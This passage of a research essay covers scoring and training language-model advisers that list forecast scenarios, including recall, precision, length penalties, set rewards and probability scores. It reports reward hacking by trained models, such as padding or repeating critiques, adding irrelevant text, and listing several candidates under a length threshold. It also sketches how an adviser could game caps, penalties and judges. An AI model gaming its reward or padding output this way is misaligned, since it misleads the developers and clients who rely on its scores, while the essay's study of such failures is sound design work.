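Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to compare two answers, critique them and pick the better one. They wanted to reward critiques that agreed with human-written ones. In a preliminary test on 49 hand-labeled examples, recall was the most accurate way to tell good critiques from bad ones. With the strongest grading model, it was right 94% of the time, against 80% for precision. But when they trained the model on recall, it wrote too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. A score that is accurate on existing answers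 can therefore still be a bad training target.

They switched to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After long training, the model exploited another loophole by repeating identical critiques, so Wang and colleagues told the grading model to check for repetition first.

A length penalty may also allow padding. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine and rewarded it for the share of the correct answer's words that it produced. The model added irrelevant text. When they penalized length, the answers became much shorter, but the model began listing several candidate answers. The penalty started only when an answer was more than eight times as long as the correct one, so the model could list several candidates without being penalized.

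Wu and colleagues solved the problem by having a larger model judge whether each answer was right. Their method scored 35 points higher than the recall reward and 19 points higher than the length penalty on that judge's scale. Those margins probably overstate the method's advantage, because the same judge supplied both the training reward and the final score.

The third case concerns emotions. The model in *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) watches a video and names the emotions it shows, in any words it likes. The score ignored synonyms, so extra words cost nothing and might match a correct label. The model's lists grew long. Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the score when the model gives more labels (n) than the correct answer has (m):

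| Multiplier | With 6 labels when 3 are correct | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 68.4 |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.1 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.8 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.4 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the score by one point or less, although the strictest also made the training reward deteriorate. A tester shouldn't copy these formulas for scenarios, because a forecasting question usually has only one outcome, which makes m equal to 1. The second and third penalties then both become the 1/size rule, which never rewards adding a second scenario. The first penalty is the mildest in the table but becomes the harshest, because log 1 is zero and any list of two or more scenarios scores zero.

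Like an AI adviser, each of these models had to decide how many items to offer. But none of them gives advice about the future, and their tasks had correct answers available throughout training. These cases show that training on recall can produce padding, but not how much an AI adviser would pad.

### Advisers already in use

Many people already use AI code reviewers as advisers. The tools list possible problems in a proposed change to a program, and the developer decides what to fix. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that 60% of valid comments by human reviewers led to changes, compared with 0.9 to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 proposals that only AI tools had reviewed and that developers closed without adopting. In 60% of these proposals, at most 30% of the comments were useful. Because the sample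 included only failed proposals, it may make the tools look worse than they usually are.

A comment that developers ignore may still be useful. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tracked 18 tools across more than 500,000 code changes and counted a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it. On more than half of the changes, nobody did anything after the AI commented, which could mean that the comments were useless or that nobody read them. Experts who read 150 comments found that 61% identified real issues. Developers may therefore ignore good advice too, perhaps because they have already read too much bad advice.

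Medical diagnosis is closer to scenario advice, because a doctor also lists possibilities before knowing which is true. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, gave models the records available when emergency patients were admitted to a hospital and asked for diagnoses. The hospital had recorded about 1.4 per patient. The table uses only recorded diagnoses that the early evidence fully supported:

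| | Diagnoses listed per patient | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.8 | 83% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after five short examples | 2.8 | 68% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4 | 77% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5, after five short examples | 2.2 | 59% | 30% |
| Experienced clinician | 2.6 | 68% | 20% |
| Small model trained on the hospital's records | 1.2 | 54% | 48% |

Giving Claude five examples cut its list by half, so much of the list's length depended on how the researchers asked. But the clinician also listed more diagnoses than the hospital had recorded, and Li and colleagues decline to call the longer lists unwarranted. The hospital's records contain only the diagnoses it billed for, so a heart attack that a doctor rightly considered and ruled out counts as an error. A scenario test has the same weakness, because at least two of three well-chosen scenarios about the tariff will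 not happen.

Models can also pad their lists without an explicit reward for recall. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of skin-disease diagnosis, reports that preference alignment, which trains models toward the answers people prefer, leads them to list more possible diagnoses. This raises recall but lowers precision, especially in smaller models.

### People under blame

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the two-threshold problem in people. Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to warn of the September 11 attacks, and then for warning of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. After a miss, an agency lowers its threshold for issuing warnings. This produces false alarms, and after being criticized for those, the agency raises the threshold again. It moves between two kinds of error without getting better at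 telling real threats from false ones.

Analysts can also protect themselves by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical estimate that North Korea will quite likely continue its current policy, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts toward either confrontation or conciliation. They observe that it "covers all the scenario bases". It would look right after a nuclear attack, an economic reform or no change at all. Their argument draws on the agencies' history and on research in psychology, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much the blame reduces accuracy.

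When people aren't afraid of blame, they tend to make the opposite mistake and cover too little. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 students answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure were right. The ranges contained the answer 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide.

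People who receive estimates seem to prefer narrow ones. In the earlier experiments reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, also by Yaniv and Foster, participants ranked estimates by preference. In one example, they saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and learned that the correct answer was 159. Although only the second range contained it, 90% preferred the first. They had some reason to, because the narrow range was off by only 9 and the wide one was almost uninformative. Missing a scenario may be much more serious, because preparing for a higher tariff doesn't bring a firm close to being prepared for an import ban.

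Yaniv and Foster also point out that people reward an informative estimate immediately but can reward an accurate one only after the answer is known, which takes a year in the importer's case. An adviser trained on the ratings clients give when they read the list may learn to make its lists too narrow, while one trained on complaints after a miss will probably learn to make them too broad. Neither kind of feedback is likely to put the adviser's threshold at 0.12.

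### Leaving too much out

A tester who worries only about padding might score precision alone. The adviser can then score well by giving one safe scenario and omitting the rest. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, June 2026) measured this problem in explanations of Formula 1 race strategy. Timing data from 157 races made it possible to list every fact a good explanation should contain, so the study could measure recall as well as precision.

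In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models, 0.89, but included only 46% of the relevant facts. Its F1 score of 0.61 was the lowest, though four of the other five models were within 0.04 of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 score, 0.83, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84. In English, grok-4.3 included 84% of the facts and had the best F1 score of the six. A precision-only score would have hidden the large difference between grok-4.3's recall in the two languages.

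When Santillana told five models to state every fact that the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. None of these models were trained on precision in the study, so the results don't show whether such training causes omission. The small model in the hospital study is better evidence. After training on recorded diagnoses, it listed fewer diagnoses than the hospital had recorded and found just over half of the recorded ones.

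Some models leave out too much even without a precision score. *DIPSY* (2026), which tests models in psychiatric interviews, finds that most have higher precision than recall and rule out plausible disorders too early. Experts' ratings of the models' lists correlated slightly more with recall (0.44) than with precision (0.37). Before adding any penalty, a tester should check whether a particular adviser lists too many scenarios or too few.

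The F1 score has its own threshold, so it isn't a neutral compromise. On a question with one outcome, a list of s scenarios that includes the outcome has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/s, which gives an F1 score of 2/(s + 1). In the tariff dispute, the average F1 score is 0.40 for listing A alone, 0.43 for A and B, and 0.40 for A to C. F1 is therefore highest with two scenarios, but this firm wants three.

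### Caps and charges

The simplest remedy for padding is to limit the number of scenarios. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) allows seven diagnoses per attempt on 302 published hospital cases. The model must map each diagnosis to a standard medical concept and gets credit only for concepts on a fixed reference list, so repeating a diagnosis in different words doesn't raise its score.

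An adviser can get around a cap by combining outcomes. If limited to three scenarios, it could write "the tariff stays the same", "the tariff falls or disappears" and "the government tightens its restrictions". These cover all six outcomes, but the last one doesn't separate the import ban from a higher tariff. The tester can prevent this by counting the outcomes that each scenario covers, or by reporting the false-match rate described earlier. A cap also doesn't prevent padding on easy questions, where an adviser can list three scenarios when one would do.

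Penalizing longer lists discourages an adviser from filling empty places, but the adviser can avoid the penalty by combining several outcomes into one scenario. It can also move extra scenarios somewhere the tester doesn't count, such as a closing paragraph on "other risks to watch". Any possibility mentioned in the answer should therefore either count toward the list's length or be ineligible to count as a hit. The penalty should start with the first scenario, because if some scenarios are exempt, the adviser has an incentive to use the whole exemption.

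### Requiring probabilities

If the adviser gives every scenario a probability, the firm can apply its own threshold. For example, it can ignore everything below 12% and read only three of the adviser's six scenarios. Probabilities also make it harder for the adviser to be vague by using words like "could", which, as Tetlock and Mellers note, one reader may take to mean 20% and another 80%.

The adviser can still add dozens of scenarios at 0.1% each, since proper scores hardly penalize them. A tester might count a hit only if the adviser gave the scenario a probability of at least 12%, but the adviser would then have a reason to exaggerate. By raising D from 10% to 12% and lowering A by the same amount, it would gain 10 points of coverage and worsen its average Brier score by only 0.0008. A calibration check would need about 900 such scenarios before the difference between 10% and 12% reached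 twice its standard error. It is safer to use the 12% line to decide what the firm reads, and to score the adviser only on its probabilities and the length of its list.

### Credit for what each scenario adds

A tester can also credit each scenario with only the coverage it adds to those above it on the list. In the tariff dispute, A earns 40 points, B earns 25, and a second version of A earns nothing. This stops duplicates from earning points, but an unlikely outcome such as the import ban still earns 4, so the tester must also subtract the 12-point penalty for having to consider it.

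Because credit depends on the order of the list, an adviser trained on this score would learn to put its vaguest scenario first. If it begins with "tensions continue in some form", that scenario gets 90 points and leaves almost none for the specific scenarios below it. The tester can reverse this incentive by crediting a hit to the most specific matching scenario, meaning the one with the lowest false-match rate, and deducting points for the rest.

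The tester can also measure how much the whole list improves on a generic one. For trade disputes, a generic list might be "the tariff stays the same, falls or rises". If that covers 72% of past disputes and the adviser's lists of three cover 80%, the adviser has added 8 points. Li and colleagues included such a baseline, which gave every patient the three most common diagnoses. Its recall was 8% and its precision was 3%, so the leading models' long lists were clearly more than generic lists.

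A weak generic list would make any adviser look good in this comparison, so the list should come from past outcomes and be as long as the adviser's. The tester should reward the adviser for added coverage, not for differing from the generic list. Otherwise the adviser could score well by leaving out "the tariff stays the same", the most likely outcome. On some questions, including the tariff dispute, the generic list is the best one, so only the average over many questions is informative.

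### Reviewing the scenarios that didn't happen

All of these scores depend on whether a scenario came true. A reviewer can instead ask whether the scenario was worth considering when the adviser wrote it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) does this for lists of diagnoses. It judges a list by the evidence available at the time, using a key prepared for each case that names acceptable alternatives and dangerous conditions that could be mistaken for something milder. A model doesn't lose marks just because the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed wasn't first on its list.

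For the importer, a reviewer could mark each scenario as useful, redundant or irrelevant. The reviewer should do this before the outcome is known, because people who know the outcome exaggerate how predictable it was. The adviser can influence the reviewer by adding convincing detail. Showing the reviewer only a one-sentence summary of each scenario would reduce this effect.

The firm can also record which scenarios changed its plans, much as Zhang and colleagues recorded which suggestions developers acted on. Across 11 code-review tools, that measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with experts' judgments of the comments. But Zhang and colleagues warn that developers may act on suggestions because they are easy rather than useful. An adviser trained on this measure could fill its list with scenarios that require only a phone call or a minor contract change.

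### Keeping rare disasters on the list

Every penalty for length is open to the objection that it removes unlikely scenarios first, including some that are disasters. With a length penalty of 0.12, the adviser's score falls by 0.08 on average if it mentions the import ban, even though a ban would cost the firm $10 million.

The hospital study suggests that this is a real danger. Li and colleagues looked separately at six conditions that need immediate treatment, including heart attack, stroke and sepsis:

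| | Share of recorded cases found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 25–28% |
| Experienced clinician | 78% | 44% |
| Small model trained on the hospital's records | 54% | 78% |

The small model had the best overall F1 score but missed almost half of the emergencies, many of which the early evidence couldn't yet confirm. When the researchers counted only confirmed emergencies, the model found 85%, more than any other system. Training on confirmed diagnoses had rewarded it for leaving out unconfirmed dangers, which doctors need to hear about. The clinician warned more readily about dangerous conditions but was still right far more often than Claude, and no system matched that balance.

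Weighting scenarios by their stakes answers the objection without lowering the threshold for everything. This drops the assumption that all six outcomes cost the same. With the stockpile figures used earlier, the ban's threshold is about 3%, so at a probability of 4% it belongs on the list. Free trade and the quota still have a threshold of 12% and stay off. The firm's list is then A, B, C and F, whereas a general threshold of 3% would have included all six.

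An adviser that sets its own weights can exaggerate the stakes to justify an unlikely scenario, for example by claiming that one with a probability of 0.01% would cost $5 billion. The client should therefore name the losses it couldn't survive, and put a figure on each, before the adviser answers. The adviser then gives a probability for each loss in a separate part of the answer, where it can't add items. If it thinks of a disaster that the client has overlooked, the adviser can list it as an ordinary scenario, with the usual penalty, until the client has set a weight.

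Testers can't rely on past outcomes alone to penalize advisers for leaving out rare disasters. If each of 20 disputes has a 4% chance of ending in a ban, there is a 44% chance that none of them does. In that case, an adviser that never mentions bans would have a better record than one that correctly warned of the risk every time. The tester has to check the answers for the named disasters. Under the clinical rubric, for example, an answer gets the lowest mark if it misses a dangerous condition that the evidence pointed to.

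Tetlock and Mellers propose a similar division of work for intelligence agencies. Analysts would give probabilities and receive a neutral score for accuracy, while elected officials would decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. They expect officials to resist, because few politicians want to admit that they would accept any chance of missing a radiological bomb, even though ruling out every miss would mean unlimited false alarms. A company's managers may be just as reluctant to write down which disasters they would leave off the list. If they don't, the adviser's threshold will determine which ones are left off.

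## Training a model to produce useful sets

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program gives the answer a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, the model tends to propose the same few answers. A developer can counter this by rewarding a whole list of answers, or by training the model to give good probabilities and building the list from those.

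### Why rewarding one right answer narrows a model

Suppose a model names one outcome each time it gets a question like the tariff dispute. It will be right 26% of the time if it names each outcome as often as that outcome happens, and 40% of the time if it always names A. The reward therefore pushes it toward naming A on every attempt, and it stops mentioning the import ban. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this collapse comes from maximizing the average reward itself, which would explain why it persists even when developers tune the training carefully.

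A question with several right answers works a little differently, because the reward is then indifferent to variety. A model that repeats one right answer forever gets the same perfect score as a model that gives them all. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model)

where KL measures how far the probabilities have moved and β sets the weight of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the ideal result is the original model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their old proportions. That would preserve plenty of variety, but a real model can only approximate it, and a small β favors the wrong kind of approximation.

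In Dymetman's toy example, the ideal model gives three right answers with probabilities of 20, 44 and 36%. One imperfect model nearly keeps those proportions and is right 93% of the time. Another gives the same answer 88% of the time and is right 98% of the time. Working through the formula shows that the repetitive model scores better when β, the weight on the penalty, is below about 0.06. Some developers now leave the penalty out.

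### How much variety training removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the versions from each stage of training. The researchers drew 16 answers to each question on 15 tasks and calculated the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table gives this distance as a share of the original model's figure.

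| Version of Olmo 3 | After imitating example answers | After training on preferred answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety happened before reinforcement learning began. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and that stage removed 62% of the variety. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model and regained some variety from a broader set of examples. The reward is therefore only part of the explanation, and a developer who teaches an adviser from sample scenario lists should collect them from many sources. The reward can still remove a lot of variety on particular tasks, such as school mathematics, where the Instruct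 version lost 37% of the original variety during reinforcement learning.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one coding test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it improved less, solving 49 to 61% of the school problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

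The narrowing is easy to overlook because the wording often stayed varied or became more varied while the meaning converged. The Vendi score, which estimates how many of the 16 answers are effectively different, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Turning off the Think version's reasoning didn't restore any variety.

These were independent samples from models with 7 billion parameters. When an adviser writes its whole list in one response, each new item can depend on the earlier ones, so the adviser may do better than its repeated samples suggest.

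### Rewarding the list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write several answers in one response and reward it for the number that are correct:

reward = Σ 1[answer i is correct]

The list has a fixed length, which is three answers in most of the experiments. When a question has only one correct answer, the reward is the same as coverage with a fixed number of scenarios. In the tariff dispute, the best list is therefore A, B and C, with an expected reward of 0.80. The reward is zero if two of the model's answers have the same text after minor clean-up.

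They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 25,000 medical cases, each with a list of acceptable diagnoses. They also trained it on general-knowledge questions with some of the necessary evidence removed. These questions each have one right answer that the model often can't determine, which makes them closer to forecasting.

| Training and prompt | Diagnosis: correct answers per set | Diagnosis: top answer correct | Missing evidence: correct answers per set | Missing evidence: top answer correct |
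|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trained on one answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Trained on sets of three | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

On diagnosis, training on sets raised the number of correct answers from 0.62 to 0.79, while the accuracy of the top answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 0.42 when it was asked for three diagnoses, so the loss seems to come from writing a list, not from the set reward. Prompting also produced more than half of the gain on the questions with missing evidence, so a developer should try prompting before training.

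The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't encourage the model to put its best answer first. A client who wants both a good list and a good single forecast could reward them separately. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) does this by training one model to write several candidate solutions and then combine them into a final answer. The candidates get a reward if any of them is right, and the final answer gets its own. Another option, from *Poly-EPO* (2026), is to keep the answers as separate samples but give the whole group a shared reward.

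Set training worked best on coding, where the number of different correct programs rose from 0.98 to 1.35 per set and the accuracy of the top answer rose from 0.29 to 0.49. However, the test counted programs as different if their structure differed at all. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three programs counted as different use the same method, turning the numbers into text and comparing the lengths.

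The same weakness would be more serious with scenarios, because a check for identical text doesn't catch paraphrases. Suppose an adviser writes "the tariff stays at 25%" in three ways and the judge accepts all three when A happens. The adviser's expected reward is 3 × 0.40, or 1.20, which is more than the 0.80 it would get for listing A, B and C. A developer who uses this reward for scenarios should give credit for each outcome only once.

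### Adding probabilities to the reward

Puri and colleagues also train a version that states its confidence in each answer. It builds on a method for single answers from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence q:

reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore earns the most reward by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true probability. On general-knowledge questions, training with this reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%.

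The point for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues also show that the logarithmic score can't simply replace the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, an honest "A, 40%" in the tariff dispute would have an expected reward of 0.40 − 0.67, or −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score zero.

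For a list of K answers, Puri and colleagues average the squared errors and call the result the Multi-Brier score:

Multi-Brier = (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − 1[answer i is correct])²

The full reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error. If the model could choose the length of its list, it could raise its reward by padding the list. A list containing only "A, 40%" has an expected squared error of 0.24. Including two impossible outcomes at zero confidence adds no error but triples the number of answers, so the average falls to 0.08. The expected reward doubles from 0.16 to 0.32, although the client gets no new information.

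The fixed length prevents this. With three places to fill, the honest list A, B and C has an expected reward of 0.80 − 0.185, or about 0.62, so real alternatives are worth far more than filler. A developer who wants lists of varying length should add up the errors instead of averaging them, and apply a penalty for each answer listed. An honest answer then contributes p² minus the penalty, and a penalty of 0.0064 again gives the list A to D.

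On diagnosis, training with the Multi-Brier score cut the average gap between the stated and actual chance that the set contained a correct answer from 13 percentage points to 2. On the questions with missing evidence, the gap barely narrowed, from 47 to 44. The model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, leaving no residual, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward favored a lower total, but the model didn't learn this during training. An adviser with the same tendency would tell the importer that A, B and C were the only possibilities, so a developer may have to ask for the residual explicitly.

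### Rewarding differences between forecasts

Training a model to answer forecasting questions in free text requires a way to reward correct answers even when their wording differs from the recorded outcome. Chang and colleagues' training method, SCATTER, uses text embeddings for this. For each question, the model writes five lists of ten hypotheses. Each hypothesis gets a score q, its cosine similarity to the closest recorded outcome, and each list gets three rewards.

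The validity reward is the average of q over the list:

validity = (1/10) Σ qᵢ

On its own, this acts like the 1/size rule from the section on lists without probabilities. The average is highest when every hypothesis is a copy of the best one.

The second reward pays for differences within a list, averaged over all pairs:

within-list diversity = average of (1 − similarity of i and j) × √(qᵢqⱼ)

The third pays a list for containing hypotheses unlike those in the other four lists. For each hypothesis, the program finds the distance to the nearest hypothesis in another list, and then averages these distances with more weight on hypotheses that have a high q:

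between-list diversity = average distance to the other lists × √validity

The total reward is the sum of the three. The diversity reward can make two different hypotheses score higher than two copies of a more valid one. Leaving out the third reward, two copies of a hypothesis with a q of 0.8 score 0.8 for validity and 0 for diversity. Two hypotheses with a q of 0.7 each and a similarity of 0.6 to each other score 0.7 for validity and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for diversity, for a total of 0.98.

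Because of the square roots, absurd hypotheses get little credit for being different. But q measures how closely a hypothesis resembles what happened, not how plausible it was. If the tariff stays at 25%, a sensible warning about an import ban gets diversity credit only to the extent that its text resembles "the tariff stays at 25%". If an exact judge gave every hypothesis a q of 0 or 1, two mutually exclusive scenarios would never get credit for their difference, so the method depends on embeddings being imprecise.

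The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on OpenForecast. The model generates sixteen lists of ten hypotheses for each question. The valid ratio is the percentage of these 160 hypotheses that are relevant and don't repeat an earlier one.

| Training | Valid ratio | Hit according to embeddings | Hit according to a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.07% | 20.6% | 25.9% |
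| Validity reward only | 0.87% | 27.9% | 25.7% |
| SCATTER without the gate | 17.77% | 24.6% | 19.3% |
| SCATTER | 9.14% | 41.9% | 30.3% |

The model collapsed when it was trained with only the validity reward. Its valid ratio of 0.87% means that between one and two of its 160 hypotheses counted as distinct. A Llama model trained the same way scored 0.62% on the OpenEP questions, which is the score for repeating a single hypothesis 160 times. Removing the gate nearly doubled the number of distinct hypotheses compared with full SCATTER, but made the model less likely than the untrained model to include what happened.

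The gain is much smaller when measured by the judge than by embeddings, and by either measure it takes 160 hypotheses, more than any client will read. On a single list of ten, the judge found a hit on 8.6% of questions for SCATTER and 11.8% for the collapsed model, whose ten hypotheses were versions of one good guess. Diversity helped only over many lists, where the collapsed model added nothing new.

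### When the trained measure and the judge disagree

The results on OpenEP, whose questions Chang and colleagues didn't use for training, are a warning about the reward itself. These are the Qwen model's hit rates on a single list of ten:

| Stage of training | According to embeddings | According to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| After imitating sample lists | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| After SCATTER's rewards | 16.3% | 9.7% |

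The embedding measure that the model was trained on more than tripled, while the judge found fewer hits than before any training. Most of the decline in hits came from the stage of imitating sample lists, and training with rewards then reversed some of it. A developer who looked only at the embedding measure would have seen steady progress. With all 160 hypotheses, the judge's figure for Qwen rose from 32.2% to 35.6%, but for Llama it fell from 33.3% to 25.6% while the embedding figure almost doubled. The Qwen gain amounts to only three of the 90 OpenEP questions used here.

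Chang and colleagues checked their results with two other embedding models, and both also showed an improvement on the single list. The check isn't conclusive, because all three embeddings may give high scores to the same superficial resemblance. The earlier question about Orbán's talks with Putin suggests what this looks like. SCATTER's ten hypotheses sound like news about the right subject, but none mentions Putin, and some mostly repeat the background, such as Hungary taking over the presidency of the EU Council. By contrast, the untrained model's list is at least about the two leaders.

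A developer should keep a separate judge, preferably checked by people, and stop training when the scores it gives the model fall. Using a reliable judge for the reward would be better still, although the model may then learn to exploit that judge's errors, much as models trained on recall learned to pad their sets.

### Training a distribution and choosing the list afterward

Knoche and colleagues use the logarithmic score, rather than any list score, to train a model that predicts where a road user will be. They turn its predictions into six paths only when a particular contest requires them. Their procedures for doing this, called TraDiE policies, are each designed for a different score. All of them begin by drawing 3,000 possible endpoints from the model's distribution.

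For a window score such as miss rate or soft mAP, the policy chooses the endpoint that would count as a hit for the most of the 3,000 samples. It sets those samples aside and repeats the process with the rest until it has six endpoints. The confidence in each endpoint is the share of samples that it hits and the earlier endpoints missed. For the distance score minFDE, the policy starts with six random samples as its endpoints and moves them in 300 small steps to reduce the average distance from each sample to the nearest endpoint. It does this ten times from different starting points and keeps the best result.

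In the tariff dispute, if an adviser with the correct probabilities produced 1,000 sample answers, about 400 would be A, 250 would be B and 150 would be C. The window policy would choose A, B and C in that order, with confidences of 40%, 25% and 15%. With a list cost of 0.08, it would stop after D, because E would add only about 60 samples.

These policies produced the Waymo results in the section on closest-scenario scores. The window policy had a miss rate of 9.0%, compared with 10.8% for the best rival, which combined several models. The distance policy had a minFDE of 1.03 meters, compared with 1.05.

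A separate comparison shows how much the training objective matters. "Before" means the paths the model gives directly, and "after" means the paths the policies choose.

| Training | Miss rate, before and after | minFDE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 13.1%, 10.4% | 1.05 m, 1.08 m |
| Logarithmic score at each time step | 14.4%, 9.0% | 1.22 m, 1.02 m |

The model trained on the logarithmic score did worse on both measures when judged by its direct output, but it produced a better distribution, which the policies could use. The winner-takes-all model had learned to place six good paths, not to describe its uncertainty, so relying on its distribution made minFDE slightly worse.

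The policies failed badly with another model, QCNet. In one version, its minFDE rose from 1.34 to 2.96 meters. QCNet represents uncertainty along the road user's last heading, which is the wrong direction on a curve. Knoche and colleagues think that it compensates by overestimating uncertainty in every direction, which makes the policy spread the six endpoints too widely. The window scores still improved, because most of the probability was in roughly the right places. The quality of the distribution limits how well a policy can perform, so the policy's results are also a useful test of the distribution.

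Knoche and colleagues report results only for Waymo's data, and early tests on Argoverse 2 suggested that the model fitted its training cases too closely. The policies also choose endpoints separately for 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead, so the points may not form a path that a car could drive. An adviser that chose scenarios for each quarter separately could likewise produce quarters that could not follow one another.

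### Which approach suits open-ended questions

Deriving the list from probabilities is useful for advice because the same probabilities can serve clients with different thresholds. A model trained to write the best three scenarios may have to be retrained for each new requirement, and its developer has to get the reward right before training.

Free-text questions are difficult because they have no ready-made distribution. TraDiE can draw endpoints from a formula, but a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible sentences, many of which mean the same thing. Damani and colleagues note that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical.

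A developer can approximate the distribution by asking the model the question many times, grouping the answers by meaning and counting them. The narrowing described above makes this approximation less reliable. If the model mentions an import ban in 4% of its answers, 50 samples have an 87% chance of including one. If training has cut that to 0.4%, the chance is only 18%. The counts would also make A look far more certain than it is. A collapsed language model therefore understates its uncertainty, whereas QCNet exaggerated it. As with conformal prediction, no way of choosing from the samples can recover an outcome that is missing from them.

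Rewarding the list requires only a matching rule, not a distribution, so it is the easier approach to apply to scenarios today. The diagnosis results show that a model trained this way can find correct answers that a single-answer model misses. The approach's weak point is the matching rule, because the model will learn to exploit any errors in it.

The most promising design combines the two. A set reward with a fixed length, which credits each outcome once, trains the model to propose a broad pool of scenarios. A proper score then trains it to give a probability to each scenario and to the residual, and a penalty for longer lists determines which scenarios the client sees. Developers can test each part separately, so they can tell whether the adviser failed to propose the import ban or proposed it but gave it too low a probability. They will still need to check the stated probabilities on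 unfamiliar subjects. When Damani and colleagues' model gave different answers to the same question, its confidences added up to about 100% on the kind of question it had trained on, but to more than 100% on other kinds.

None of these experiments tested the combined design on forecasts. They also used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so today's leading models may gain less from such training or need it less. Training data may be a bigger obstacle. Puri and colleagues used 25,000 medical cases, and Chang and colleagues used about 13,000 forecasting questions. No firm has that many resolved trade disputes, so a developer would have to train on other kinds of events and hope the skill carries over, which it did only partly on OpenEP.

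## Testing whether the scenarios improve decisions

A firm asks for scenarios because it has a decision to make, so the most direct test of an adviser is whether the firm decides better with the adviser's list than without it. Measuring coverage can't show this, because a scenario's effect on the decision depends on what the firm stands to gain or lose and on how it uses the list.

### Planning for the average or for the worst case

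Suppose the importer can build a plant that assembles machines from imported parts, or wait a year. Building earns $10 million in outcomes A to E and loses $50 million if the government bans imports (F). Waiting earns $2 million whatever happens. With the true probabilities, building earns an average of 0.96 × $10 million − 0.04 × $50 million = $7.6 million, so a firm that wants the best average result should build. It should wait only if the probability of a ban is above about 13%.

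This firm needs to know how likely a ban is, and it can't learn that from a list without probabilities. If an adviser's probabilities are calibrated, a firm with no other information gets the best average result by acting as if they were exactly right. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this established finding with the case of a firm that wants a minimum result it can usually count on. Such a firm might accept falling below the minimum 10% of the time, and want the minimum to be as high as possible on average over its decisions.

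For this second firm, a list can be enough. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the firm has only a list with 90% coverage, its most robust choice is the action with the best worst-case result across the listed scenarios. The proof holds for any permitted miss rate below 50%. They also prove that a firm that knew all the probabilities could do no better than by applying this worst-case rule to a well-designed list.

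A list that is well designed in this sense reflects payoffs as well as probabilities. Suppose the ban had a 10% probability and free trade 4%, instead of the other way round. The shortest list with 90% coverage would be A, B, C and F. A worst-case firm would see the ban on this list and wait, which gives a floor of 2. The list A to E also has 90% coverage, but it leads the firm to build, which gives a floor of 10. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore selects the second list, which omits the ban by design. The method can omit it because the floor doesn't depend on how bad the remaining 10% of cases are. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $50 million should ask for a floor that holds 99% of the time, which puts the ban back on the list.

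### How padding and omission change the choice

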